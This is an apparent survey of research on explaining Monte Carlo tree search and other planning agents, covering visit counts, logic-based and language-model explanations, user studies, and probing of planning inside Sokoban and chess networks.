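| Explain the search together with its neural networks | The agent points out a move that its network rated poorly and the search found to be best |

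The fourth challenge is to let an agent treat explaining as one more action, with its own benefits and drawbacks. A robot short of time could weigh a longer explanation against faster progress. A chess tutor could explain only part of its reasoning so that the student works out the rest.

The first three challenges apply to any agent that works with the same person for a long time, including a reactive one. The fourth comes from classical planning, as Baier and Kaisers acknowledge. The case for treating search separately therefore depends mostly on the last two challenges and on the fact that the agent constantly revises its plan.

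### Reading the tree

Baier and Kaisers argue that an engineer who can open the search tree may still need an explanation method, because the tree can have thousands of nodes, each with its own statistics. Even the algorithm's designer has trouble debugging such a tree, and a chess student could never follow it during a game.

Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, tested whether people can find mistakes in a search-based agent's reasoning. Their agent played Tug of War, a strategy game they had built, in which two players buy buildings that produce troops in two lanes. Before each purchase, the agent paired each of 20 actions of its own with each of 10 of its opponent's, giving 200 possible states. From each of those, it paired 5 more of its own actions with 3 of its opponent's, giving 3,000 final states. The search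 covered only one minute into the future.

Three of the system's developers and two of its designers examined games that the agent had lost. The display first showed only the line of play that the agent thought best for both sides, and they could open others. They concentrated on decisions just before a sudden drop in the agent's estimated chance of winning, and on decisions where the estimates differed widely between actions. In about four hours they found several predictions that broke the rules of the game:

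- A damaged base regained health.
- Troops appeared although their owner had no building that could produce them.
- Purchases in the top lane changed the number of troops in the bottom lane.

All three errors came from the network trained to predict the next state. They suggested that the agent needed more training in certain situations, such as when its bases were nearly destroyed, which had become rare because it usually won.

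So people can get something useful from a tree without reading all of it. But these five people had built the system, the tree was small, and Lam and colleagues had designed the states to be readable. An impossible prediction is also easier to recognise than the reason for a choice, and the prediction may not have affected the choice. Trees from MCTS can be far larger. *Explainable Search* (Sironi, Wilbik and Winands, 2023), a study of the puzzle SameGame, gives an example in which the algorithm had evaluated a single move more than three million times.

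### Simulating a reactive agent's future

Another objection is that a reactive agent's future can be explained too. Anyone with a simulator can run the policy forward and show what happens. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes one method that shows the best, worst and most probable sequence of events after an action. Another compares what would follow from the agent's action with what would follow from a different one. Either method could show the bystander the ditch, even if the robot had never considered it.

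Simulating an agent's path shows what is likely to happen, which can differ from what the agent considered when it chose that path. Suppose a search-based robot turns left because it simulated that path only three times and reached the depot each time. An engineer who simulates the path 1,000 times will see the robot fall into a ditch about 300 times, and may conclude that it undervalues its own safety. The record of the search would show her that the robot never encountered the ditch in its simulations and needed to run more of them.

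The objection still holds for some users. A bystander who only wants to know whether the left path is dangerous will learn more from the engineer's 1,000 runs than from the robot's three. The search record matters to someone who wants to know why the robot chose as it did, or how to stop it from repeating the mistake.

### Neural networks inside the search

Many search-based agents stop simulating before the end of the task and use a neural network to estimate how good the resulting state is. Explaining their decisions therefore still requires explaining a network's output. In one example from Lam and colleagues, the search tree traces the agent's choice to a future state with an 88.8% chance of winning by destroying a particular base. The network produced that figure, and the tree can't show which features of the state led to it.

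A network may also determine which actions the search examines. The Tug of War agent sometimes had tens of thousands of possible actions, and its network selected the 20 that entered the tree. The tree contains no information about any other action a user might ask about.

Baier and Kaisers accept this point, and it is the reason for their sixth challenge. They compare the search to slow, deliberate thinking and the network to fast, intuitive judgement, and conclude that explaining an agent that combines them requires methods for both. This makes search less of a separate problem than their argument first suggests, though how much less depends on the agent. The delivery robot, for example, plays every simulation to the end and adds up the rewards, so it has no network estimates to explain.

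### Reasons and bookkeeping

A search also produces numbers that can be mistaken for reasons. Suppose the robot turns right after visiting the right-hand path in 900 of 1,000 simulations. UCT sent most simulations down that path because it was doing better, so the high count is a result of the path's better performance rather than the reason the robot turned right. Some programs, however, including AlphaGo, choose the action with the most visits. For them, the count is a faithful explanation of the choice, but it still omits what was good about the action.

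Langley, cited by Baier and Kaisers, draws a related distinction between process accounts, which describe the decisions made during the search, and preference accounts, which explain why one alternative ranks above another, however the agent came to consider them. A visit count is part of a process account, but most users probably want a preference account. When Sironi and colleagues asked 22 people to rate nine kinds of explanation, a bare report of a move's best score and visit count came last for usefulness, with 2.05 out of 5. It scored 3.55 for being understandable, so the wording was probably not the main problem.

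Visit counts are still useful for judging how much to trust a reason. An average return of 8 is much more reliable after 700 simulations than after three, so an engineer would want to see the visit count along with the average.

### How little work addresses search

In 2020, Baier and Kaisers sorted the existing research on explaining reinforcement learning. They cited 12 works that explain entire policies and eight that explain single decisions by agents that don't search. The only work they knew of that explained an agent planning online was by Wang and colleagues in 2016. It looked ahead no further than the next decision, in a task with few actions and outcomes. These citations were examples rather than a systematic count.

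Other researchers also found little work on explaining search. Lam and colleagues found no earlier principled study of search trees as explanations, and observed that most work on explaining reinforcement learning concerned reactive agents. Sironi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that little had been done to explain search beyond attempts to draw the trees. At the Dagstuhl seminar, the group that discussed simulation called the research "small but useful". It cited three papers on explaining MCTS, one from 2021 and two from 2024, and noted that existing work concentrates on the tree. The group recommended also using the complete simulations, which MCTS normally discards.

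These judgements are not fully independent, because Baier co-wrote the 2020 paper, organised the seminar with four others and belonged to that group. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers research up to 2024, is a useful check. It presents 238 papers as belonging directly to the field, but its main text describes none that explains an agent's own search tree. The main text mentions MCTS only as a tool for constructing readable policies. The nearest approaches are the one by Wang and colleagues and a 2021 method by Stein, which compares two subgoals by their cost and the chance of then reaching the final goal.

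The zero is partly explained by the survey's scope. The survey searched for papers on reinforcement learning and treated planning as a neighbouring field, so work on MCTS could easily be missed. The three papers cited at Dagstuhl show that the true number was small rather than zero. The survey also found that researchers rarely explain sequences of any kind. It lists 176 works on policies, 90 on single actions and 13 on sequences, with some works in more than one group. It suggests that this imbalance comes from research on classifiers, where most methods explain either one decision or the whole model.

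Research since the seminar has narrowed the gap a little. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (2025) uses a language model to turn users' questions into logical conditions, which a program checks against the tree. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (2025) looks for explanations in refinements programmers have added to the algorithm. In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) have a language model answer questions from a record of the search, and extend the tree when it contains too little evidence. These papers make progress on the first challenge, conversation, and the fifth, options the search hardly examined.

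Researchers have made less progress on explaining a plan that keeps changing. The Dagstuhl participants listed this as an open question, along with how an explanation could help a user find a better solution than the agent's. Baier and colleagues still ask in their 2026 overview how an agent should explain that it has changed its plan.

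## Methods for explaining tree search

Suppose the delivery robot runs 100 simulations at the junction before it turns right, and an engineer has told it to keep a record of them:

| First action | Simulations | Reached the depot | Ended in the ditch | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 92 | 92 | 0 | 5 |
| Left | 8 | 5 | 3 | −3.25 |

A bystander could read this table herself, but a real search tree is too large for that. An explanation has to leave out most of the record, and some of the estimates it includes may be based on as few simulations as the robot's estimate for going left.

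### Summarising the simulated futures

*Towards Explainable MCTS* (Baier and Kaisers, 2021) describes explanation tools for two board games, Connect Four and Breakthrough (a race to get a piece across the board). The tools take as input a finished search tree and a designer's list of good and bad scenarios, such as losing a certain piece.

The first is to simplify the tree by picking a few states and actions to show. If a player asks why the program prefers move d3 to move b4, the simplest version keeps only the current position, the two moves and the positions they lead to. The second is to summarise everything below each move $a$ by how often each scenario $Z$ came up there:

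$$\hat P(Z \mid a) = \frac{\text{simulations through } a \text{ that reached } Z}{\text{simulations through } a}$$

The robot can explain that going left ended in the ditch in 3 of 8 simulations and going right in none of 92. To give this explanation, ordinary MCTS would have to keep the states from its simulations.

A player questions the program by typing commands. "Explain decision" shows the principal variation, the best line of play the search found for both sides, along with the main alternatives at each step. "Why not" compares the chosen move with one the player names. "Explore" lets the player move down the tree and ask the same questions about later positions. The program also describes moves as "definitely worse" or "probably worse" depending on the confidence intervals of their values.

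These summaries can only mention scenarios the designer thought of. If the designer left out the ditch, the robot could report that the left path reaches the depot less often, but not what happens instead. The program also colours the board to show which squares winners tend to own, and advises players to concentrate on those squares. But a player may own such a square because she is already winning, in which case taking it won't help her win.

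Information theory offers a way to choose which branches to show without relying on a designer's judgement. One can measure how much an action $A$ reveals about an outcome $Z$ by their mutual information:

$$I(A;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid A)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome in bits, and $H(Z \mid A)$ is the uncertainty left once the action is known. In the robot's 100 simulations, the uncertainty about whether a run ends in the ditch is 0.19 bits, and knowing the first action reduces it to 0.08 bits. The choice at the junction therefore accounts for about 60% of the uncertainty, so an explanation should include it. If a later fork makes no difference to the outcome, a program could merge its branches. The program can compute such quantities with little computation while it builds the tree, though work on this is mostly theoretical so far.

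The measure weights each action by its visits, which is a drawback for explanation. The choice at the junction reveals 0.12 bits here, but it would have revealed 0.22 bits if the search had divided its simulations evenly and the same share of left turns had ended in the ditch. A program that cuts branches by this measure may therefore remove an option because the search rarely tried it, even though the user may want to ask about it.

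### Which information people prefer

Sironi and colleagues applied their nine kinds of explanation to SameGame, a puzzle in which the player clears a board by removing groups of blocks of the same colour. MCTS searched each position for 20 seconds, and templates turned the results into a reason for the recommended move and a reason against another move.

The explanations used search statistics, features of the board (such as the size of the colour groups) or both. They also covered different parts of the tree. For the robot, an explanation of the move alone might give the average return of 5 for going right. One that includes the alternatives would add the −3.25 for going left, and one that covers the sequence would describe the five steps to the depot. The 22 participants rated usefulness from 1 to 5:

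| Part of the tree | Statistics | Board features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The move alone | 2.05 | 3.59 | 2.95 |
| The move and its alternatives | 2.77 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| The sequence that follows | 2.59 | 3.91 | 3.55 |

Explanations based on board features were rated higher than those based on statistics in every row. Adding statistics to the board features raised the rating slightly in one row and lowered it in the other two, perhaps because the longer explanations contained too much information. But each kind of explanation came with a different board position, so some of the differences in ratings may come from the positions. Eighteen of the participants were AI experts, who may find statistics easier to use than most people would.

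Sironi and colleagues added a tenth, deliberately flawed kind of explanation that gave bad reasons for the recommended move and good reasons for the rejected one. Participants rated it 3.45 for usefulness, higher than four of the other nine kinds. The researchers suggest that its length made it seem thorough and distracted people from checking whether the reasons made sense.

### Checking a question with logic

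*Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) explains a search that assigns passengers to shared vans. Each time someone requests a trip, MCTS recommends a van after simulating future traffic and trip requests. A dispatcher who doubts the recommendation can ask about it, and the program answers by testing a logical formula on the search tree.

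Computation tree logic (CTL) is a language for statements about branching futures. Its operators have two letters. The first is A for all futures or E for at least one, and the second is X for the next state, F for some later state or G for every state from now on. AG therefore means "in all futures, at all times". Suppose the dispatcher wants to know whether passenger 1 will arrive late:

1. She fills in a question template with the passenger, the event (drop-off) and the concern (late).
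2. The program turns the question into the formula

$$AG\,(t_{\text{est}} \le t_d + t_a)$$

   where $t_{\text{est}}$ is the estimated drop-off time, $t_d$ the time the passenger requested and $t_a$ the delay allowed.

3. It checks the formula at each node of the tree and records by how many minutes any node breaks it.
4. It puts the results into an answer template.

In the paper's example, the search has simulated about 150 futures. According to the answer, the van will make about four other stops first, the delay averages 23 minutes and ranges from 19 to 27, and the van misses the requested time in about 10% of cases.

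The program needs these numbers because the formula alone is false whether one of 150 futures has a late arrival or all of them do. But the template presents 23 minutes as the expected delay, although the procedure averages only over the cases that break the rule. If a tenth of the trips are 23 minutes late and the rest are on time, the average delay is 2.3 minutes. The percentage may also mislead, since the program goes through nodes rather than simulations. The left path at the junction has two possible endings, so counting each as one node would give the ditch a probability of 50% instead of 30%.

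Even a true formula covers only the futures that the search simulated. If the robot had tried left three times and reached the depot each time, "AG (not in the ditch)" would have been true of that path in its tree.

When the dispatcher asks why the program didn't choose another van, the program first checks whether that van would break any mandatory rules, such as having enough seats. If it wouldn't, the program compares punctuality and overall scores. In one sample answer, the recommended van scores 192 and the alternative scores 35.

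An and colleagues had 82 people, about 40% of whom knew nothing about MCTS, rate explanations of five assignments. Everyone saw a map with any rule violations marked, a drawing of the search tree with its scores, and the written answers. On average, participants rated the written answers easiest to understand, most satisfying, most complete and most helpful for judging the algorithm's reliability. The written answers came first in all five scenarios, and people who knew MCTS preferred them too. The search-tree drawing became no easier to understand with practice.

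The comparison favoured the written answers in one respect, since participants could choose which questions to ask, while the map and the tree were fixed. It also measured only opinions. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers recruited participants through mailing lists and Slack messages, and 73% of them were unfamiliar with this kind of transport, so the ratings may not carry over to dispatchers. Participants mostly asked factual questions in the simpler scenarios, and asked "why not?" more often when there were more vans to choose from.

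### Language models as interpreters

*Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, by many of the same researchers, lets a dispatcher write questions freely, including ones that fit no template. A language model sorts each question into one of 26 types and translates it into variables and logic. Ordinary code then evaluates these on the tree, and the language model puts the result into words. For general questions about the algorithm or the transport service, the program instead retrieves passages from a 3,000-word knowledge base.

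The researchers wrote 620 questions with reference answers and compared their system with language models that answered directly. They used two automatic measures. FactCC estimates whether a text is factually consistent with another, and BERTScore compares their meaning. These are the scores for a single attempt:

| System | FactCC | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 alone | 25.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 with the logic | 67.9% | 86.5% |
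| GPT-4o alone | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT with the logic | 72.1% | 88.5% |

The logic greatly helped both models, but the better system still fell well short of a perfect score for factual consistency. Someone also has to redesign the question types, variables and scoring functions for each new task.

Lu and colleagues remove the logic to avoid that work. Their language model, Llama 3.3, reads the question and identifies its type and the state, action or path it concerns. The program checks whether the saved tree has enough evidence about that part, runs more simulations from there if it doesn't, and gives the visit counts, values and risks to the language model to write the answer. They tested it on FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses slippery ice without falling into holes, using 21 questions that they had written and labelled:

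| What the system had to identify | Correct |
|---|---|
| Type of question | 18 of 21 |
| State | 20 of 21 |
| Action | 15 of 21 |
| Path | 19 of 21 |
| Whether the tree held enough evidence | 21 of 21 |

The perfect score in the last row is weak evidence about language models, because that step used hand-written rules with a person involved. The researchers also found all the key evidence they looked for in 15 of the 21 final answers.

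The paper's own sample answer mentions the relevant evidence but uses it incorrectly. When asked why the agent went left, the language model wrote that the agent had rejected going down because of a 34.1% risk. The same answer later lists the risk as 78.4% for going down and 58.4% for going left. If the first figure were right, going down would have been the safer choice. The answer also omits the fourth available action without giving a reason. A program that compared each number with the tree would catch the error, but a check that only looks for a mention of risk would pass this answer.

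### Proofs and other evidence from the search

*Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, by Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, explains MCTS using evidence from refinements that improve its play. The method works in Ludii, a system with more than 1,400 games, and needs no game-specific knowledge.

The most valuable refinement records the worst and best results still possible from each position. When the search reaches the end of a game, it passes the result back up the tree and narrows these bounds. If the two bounds are equal, the search has proved the outcome. In one Connect Four position, a move had a positive average score after five simulations, equivalent to a 60% chance of winning, but the bounds proved that it loses, so the program could report the loss as certain.

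Such a proof doesn't depend on how many simulations happened to go well, but it rarely shows which action is best when chance is involved. At the junction, the lower and upper bounds are both 5 for going right, and −22 and 8 for going left. Since 8 is more than 5, the bounds don't rule out going left.

Other refinements average a move's results across the whole search, whatever the position. One of these, MAST, rated a move in a game of Breakthrough well below three alternatives. A related technique, NST, averages results for pairs of moves, and it rated the same move far above the rest as a reply to the opponent's last move. The explanation can therefore add that the move is good in this exchange but unremarkable in general.

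These averages can also produce odd explanations. In a game of Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, the program described its position as balanced, with a 54.9% chance of winning. It also described 89 of its 221 possible moves as highly likely wins, including one with an estimated chance of 100%. Its explanation for rejecting that move was a slightly lower average on another measure. A simpler explanation is that it had barely tried the move, since a move that wins its only simulation gets an estimate of 100%. The program ran 4,671 simulations and used 1,111 of them on the move it chose, while one rejected move that the paper lists had only five.

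### An option tried eight times

The robot's eight simulations of the left path have the same problem. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of single returns divided by the square root of the number of simulations. For this path, that is 13.75 divided by the square root of 8, or about 4.9. The estimate of −3.25 is therefore compatible with the true value of −1, but also with values far from either, so any answer to "why not left?" rests on little evidence.

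The evidence is better for the choice than for the estimate. Going left would be as good as going right only if the chance of ending in the ditch were 0.1 or less, and then three or more falls in eight runs would happen at most 4% of the time. So the robot has fairly good grounds for believing that right is better, and poor grounds for believing that it is better by 8.25 points. (The true difference is 6.)

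UCT makes the estimate worse because it tends to undervalue the options it neglects. After a run of bad luck on the left, it tries left less often, so the bad luck has less chance to average out. After good luck, it tries left more often, and the average soon falls to a realistic level. Baier and Kaisers point out that MCTS can ignore an action for a long time only because another one was luckier at the start.

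The obvious remedy is to search again. Baier and Kaisers provide a "think about" command that runs extra simulations of an action the user names. An and colleagues' program starts a new search from the option in question, while Lu and colleagues' program extends the existing tree from that point. If the robot runs 400 more simulations of the left path and the expected 120 end in the ditch, the average over all 408 is about −1.0 and the standard error falls to 0.7, so the robot can describe the left path much more accurately.

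In one sample answer from An and colleagues, the new search covers 74 more futures, and in 84% of them the alternative van would deliver the passenger about 33 minutes early. Participants agreed slightly more that such answers showed how accurate the algorithm was (4.08 out of 5, against 3.98 for "why not?" answers and 3.96 for factual ones), but they also found slightly more irrelevant detail in them. The standard deviations were around 1 or higher, so neither difference means much.

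A program can also reduce the problem by searching less selectively. *Exploring Explainable Multi-player MCTS-minimax Hybrids in Board Game Using Process Mining* (2025) adds a shallow search of every possible move to the simulations, because MCTS can otherwise miss a crucial move and fall into a trap.

### Explaining a decision or justifying it afterwards

The robot turned right because its average for left was −3.25 after eight simulations. If it runs 400 more after turning, those simulations can show that the turn was a good choice, but the robot didn't use them to decide. A faithful answer to "why didn't you turn left?" would say that the robot fell in three of the eight simulations, and would report the result of the new search separately.

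The difference matters most when the two searches favor different paths. Suppose the left path almost never leads to the ditch, and the three falls in the original eight simulations were bad luck. The new search would value left at about 8, above the 5 for right. That result would not justify the robot's right turn, but the original simulations would still explain it. If the robot reported only the new search, its decision would look inexplicable.

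When the new search agrees with the decision, reporting only that search does subtler harm. The bystander hears that the robot examined the left path 408 times and rejected it, so she will trust its next decision more than she should.

Whether the extra search is an explanation or a justification also depends on when it runs. Baier and Kaisers designed "think about" for use before the agent commits to an action. The program shows the best line of play from both the original and the extended search, and reports whether its recommendation has changed. If the robot then acts on the extended search, all 408 simulations are part of the reason for its action. In the procedure by An and colleagues, the program answers the dispatcher's questions and then applies its original assignment, so a new search can support or undermine the decision but cannot change it.

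An engineer needs the original visit counts to distinguish the original search from new simulations. An and colleagues put the new simulations in a separate tree, which leaves the old one intact. If a program adds them to the existing tree instead, it should save a copy first or mark the later visits.

Baier and Kaisers also let the user supply information the search lacks. A player can tell the program how the opponent would answer a certain move, and it searches again on that assumption. In another mode, the program pauses when it reaches an important future position and prompts her for the move she would make there. This can save a lot of searching, but the current version treats her advice as a fixed rule, so if she is wrong, the explanation will accurately describe a search based on her mistake.

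### What the tests measured

*Teaching People by Justifying Tree Search Decisions* (Silva, Bowling and Lelis, 2021) tested whether explanations teach people anything, which ratings don't show. The test used curling, a sport in which players slide stones toward a target, and a search algorithm that had worked out strategies by playing against itself. For each shot the algorithm recommended, the explanation system sampled other places where the stones might end up and showed the ones that looked most like the expected result. Baier and Kaisers, describing an earlier version, add that these outcomes also had to differ as much as possible in their value for the rest of the game. A learner could then see which small difference in position mattered. Silva and colleagues found that people learned non-trivial strategies this way, and believe they were the first to show this for strategies learned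 in self-play.

This is stronger evidence than a rating that the justifications are useful, but it doesn't show that they are faithful to the search. The system produces them by fitting a decision tree, and it shows outcomes only one shot ahead, although the search looked further, so a student could learn a sound strategy from reasons that played no part in the search.

The methods have had very different kinds of test:

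| Method | Test with people | Test of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of simulated futures | None | None |
| Nine kinds of SameGame explanation | Ratings by 22 people | None |
| Logic with templates | Ratings by 82 people | None separate from the logic check itself |
| Logic with a language model | None | 620 questions with reference answers |
| Evidence from search refinements | None | Worked examples only |
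| Language model reading the tree | None | 21 questions |
| Curling justifications | Learning of strategies | None against the search record |

The accuracy tests compare answers with the tree or a reference text, so an answer could score perfectly even if nobody understood it. Ratings can be high even when an explanation is inaccurate, as they were for the deceptive SameGame explanation. Neither the SameGame study nor the transport study asked participants to spot a decision that rested on too little search. A researcher could test whether people can do this by showing them the robot's answer after either 8 or 408 simulations of the left path and asking how much they would bet that turning right was better.

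## Neural networks that plan internally

An engineer can save a search tree and read it later. A robot that runs only a trained network leaves no such record, so when it turns right at a junction, the engineer can't tell whether the network compared the two paths or just recognised the junction. Some networks do compute future moves in their activations, the numbers computed between input and output. These agents look reactive because nobody gave them a model of the environment or a search algorithm.

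### Improving with time to think

The first evidence of internal planning came from an agent's behaviour. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent, DRC, has a memory laid out like the board and updates it several times before each move. It learned by ordinary reinforcement learning and solved 99% of new levels at the basic difficulty, compared with 84% for an agent designed to simulate future steps.

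Guez and colleagues then made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The agents solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, with no further training and no change to the board. A simpler network with memory did not improve when it waited. A fixed rule for turning a screen into an action would not benefit from waiting either, so the agents were probably using the time to compute something.

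Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by what an agent can do, such as using extra time well, and left open how the agent does it. This definition isn't enough for an explanation, because someone who asks which route the agent expected to take needs to know what the plan contains.

### Telling a plan from a shortcut

Researchers look for the contents of a network's plan with a probe, a small model trained to read a concept from the network's activations. A linear probe gives each possible answer $k$ the score $w_k \cdot g$, where $g$ is a list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of learned weights, and picks the answer with the highest score. To train a probe for future moves, researchers record many games and use the agent's later moves as the correct answers.

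An accurate probe doesn't prove that there is a plan. Suppose a probe can tell, while the delivery robot is still at the junction, that it will turn left at the next corner. The network may have planned that turn. Or it may only have registered a red wall that happens to stand on routes with a left turn, in which case the probe has found a correlation that plays no part in the turn. Three checks help to separate a plan from a shortcut like this:

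- **Prediction.** The probe should do better than a similar probe that sees only the raw input or the activations of an untrained network. Otherwise the probe may be working out the answer itself.
- **Intervention.** If researchers change the activations so that the probe reads "right", the robot should turn right at the corner. A random change of the same size should not have this effect.
- **Consequences.** If a barrier blocks the left turn, the network should drop that turn from its plan before the robot gets there. A memorised routine could pass the other two checks and fail this one.

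Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar standard, counting an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

### Planned pushes in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues applied this standard to a DRC agent. For every square of the board, they trained probes to predict the direction, if any, in which the agent would next push a box off that square, and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe used only the 32 activations that one layer keeps for that square, and it did far better than probes given the board itself. When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets.

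Next they wrote different plans into the network by adding a probe's weights to the activations for a square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short way or a long way to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push the last box along a short or a long route. It normally takes the short one. They added "never" to squares on the short route and a single arrow at the start of the long one, so the network had to fill in the rest. In the network's last layer, these edits made the agent solve the level the long way this often:

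| Intended change | Using the probe's weights | Using random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Walk the long way | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Push the box the long way | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The evidence about consequences is less systematic. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the arrows first trace an attractive but blocked route, then change to a longer one that works. They also found that the arrows became more accurate while the agent stood still, which may be why waiting helps. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time only once probes could read its planned moves well.

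Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on harder levels. Their probe for box movements was over 90% accurate up to 50 steps ahead. They also showed how far prediction and intervention can come apart. The table gives each probe's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false predictions, and how often changing what the probe read changed the agent's action to match:

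| What the probe reads | F1 score (out of 100) | Action changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which each box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box is right fairly often, but an explanation based on it ("the agent went left because it had chosen that box") would cite something that barely affects the agent's actions. The figure for box directions is an underestimate, because the agent often resists a change that would get a box stuck. The figure rises to 82.5% if an attempt counts as successful when at least one of the three other directions works.

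The plan also explains why the agent sometimes walks in a seemingly pointless circle back to where it started. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times, and that the agent often circles before a push it can't undo. It seems to have learned to circle to give itself more time to plan.

### How the Sokoban network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. The network stores 96 numbers for each square, and they inspected all 96 "channels" by hand. In 59 of them, a high number at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a certain direction, so one can read the plan without a probe. The network builds its plan roughly as follows:

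1. It marks short pieces of path next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these pieces a square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and turns mainly when it can't go straight on.
3. It puts negative numbers at obstacles. These spread back along a path that runs into one and erase its last few steps, which lets another route grow.
4. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

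When the researchers wiped the stored contents of the 59 path channels at each step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and wiping 37 path channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3%. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one soon took over. After the researchers cut the connections through which the routes suppress each other, both stayed active. Four other networks they trained separately had similar structures.

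This meets the check on consequences better than examples of changing arrows do, because the mechanism shows how a wall removes a route from the plan. It also changes the answer to whether the agent considers alternatives. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign of two plans at the same time and concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by comparing the values of several plans. The later work did find competing routes present at the same time, though the network compares them very differently from MCTS.

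Knowing the mechanism can also correct an observer's explanation of the agent's choice. The network's path channels don't represent a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route's pieces meet first, and the researchers were able to exploit this to make it take the longer one. An observer might instead say that the agent takes the shorter route to save steps, because it lost a little reward for every step in training. In Knobe and Malle's terms, that penalty is part of the causal history of the choice, not the agent's reason for it.

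### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with MCTS. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that had one winning line and that Leela's network solved but a weaker network did not. They count each player's turn as a move, so the first move is Leela's, the second is the opponent's reply and the third is Leela's follow-up.

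The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. This made it possible to test individual squares by activation patching:

1. Run the network on the puzzle.
2. Run it on a slightly altered position in which the winning move no longer works.
3. Copy the activations for one square, in one layer, from the altered run into the original run.
4. Measure how far this lowers the log odds of the correct first move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability.

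In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the square the researchers had altered, lowered the log odds by 0.55, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to about 37%.

They also found a connection that carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Cutting this one connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

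Leela's network therefore passes the check on prediction. The interventions show that it uses information about its later move, but they are less specific than those in Sokoban. Jenner and colleagues damaged that information; they did not replace it with a different third move and check whether the first move changed to suit it. They also looked at only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not say whether the network compares alternatives. Their choice of puzzles favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there, compared with 47% of the puzzles they started from. The effects were weaker in the rest.

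*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found weaker signs of look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which the network was split between two lines of play. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the first move of the other more likely, which we would expect if the network compares where both lines lead. However, the network handled different types of position differently. For example, it relied on different connections when checkmate was near. Cruz concludes that he can't tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

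### A plan the network does not follow

Even when a network does form a plan, that plan may not explain the move it chooses. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the final stage of Leela's network to its middle layers to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer preferred the winning move but the final output did not. Some of these winning moves led to immediate checkmate.

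When they repeated Jenner's tests on these puzzles, look-ahead seemed to work normally. Probes read the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, and disrupting it made the winning first move even less likely. The last layers then shifted toward safer play, and in 68.3% of the puzzles the network chose a quiet move. In 97% of them, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose.

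To test whether caution was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved, so the caution is sometimes useful.

A commentator who read the winning line from the middle layers and gave it as the reason for Leela's move would be describing a plan that the network computed but did not follow. Evidence that a network usually uses its plans is therefore not enough to explain a particular move. The commentator would also need to check that changing the plan changes that move. The full engine complicates this further because, with enough search, it finds the winning move and overrides the network's choice.

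### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A probe can only find concepts that someone thought to look for. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. But human concepts may miss much of what a strong network has learned. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another chess network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers that make the network play well.

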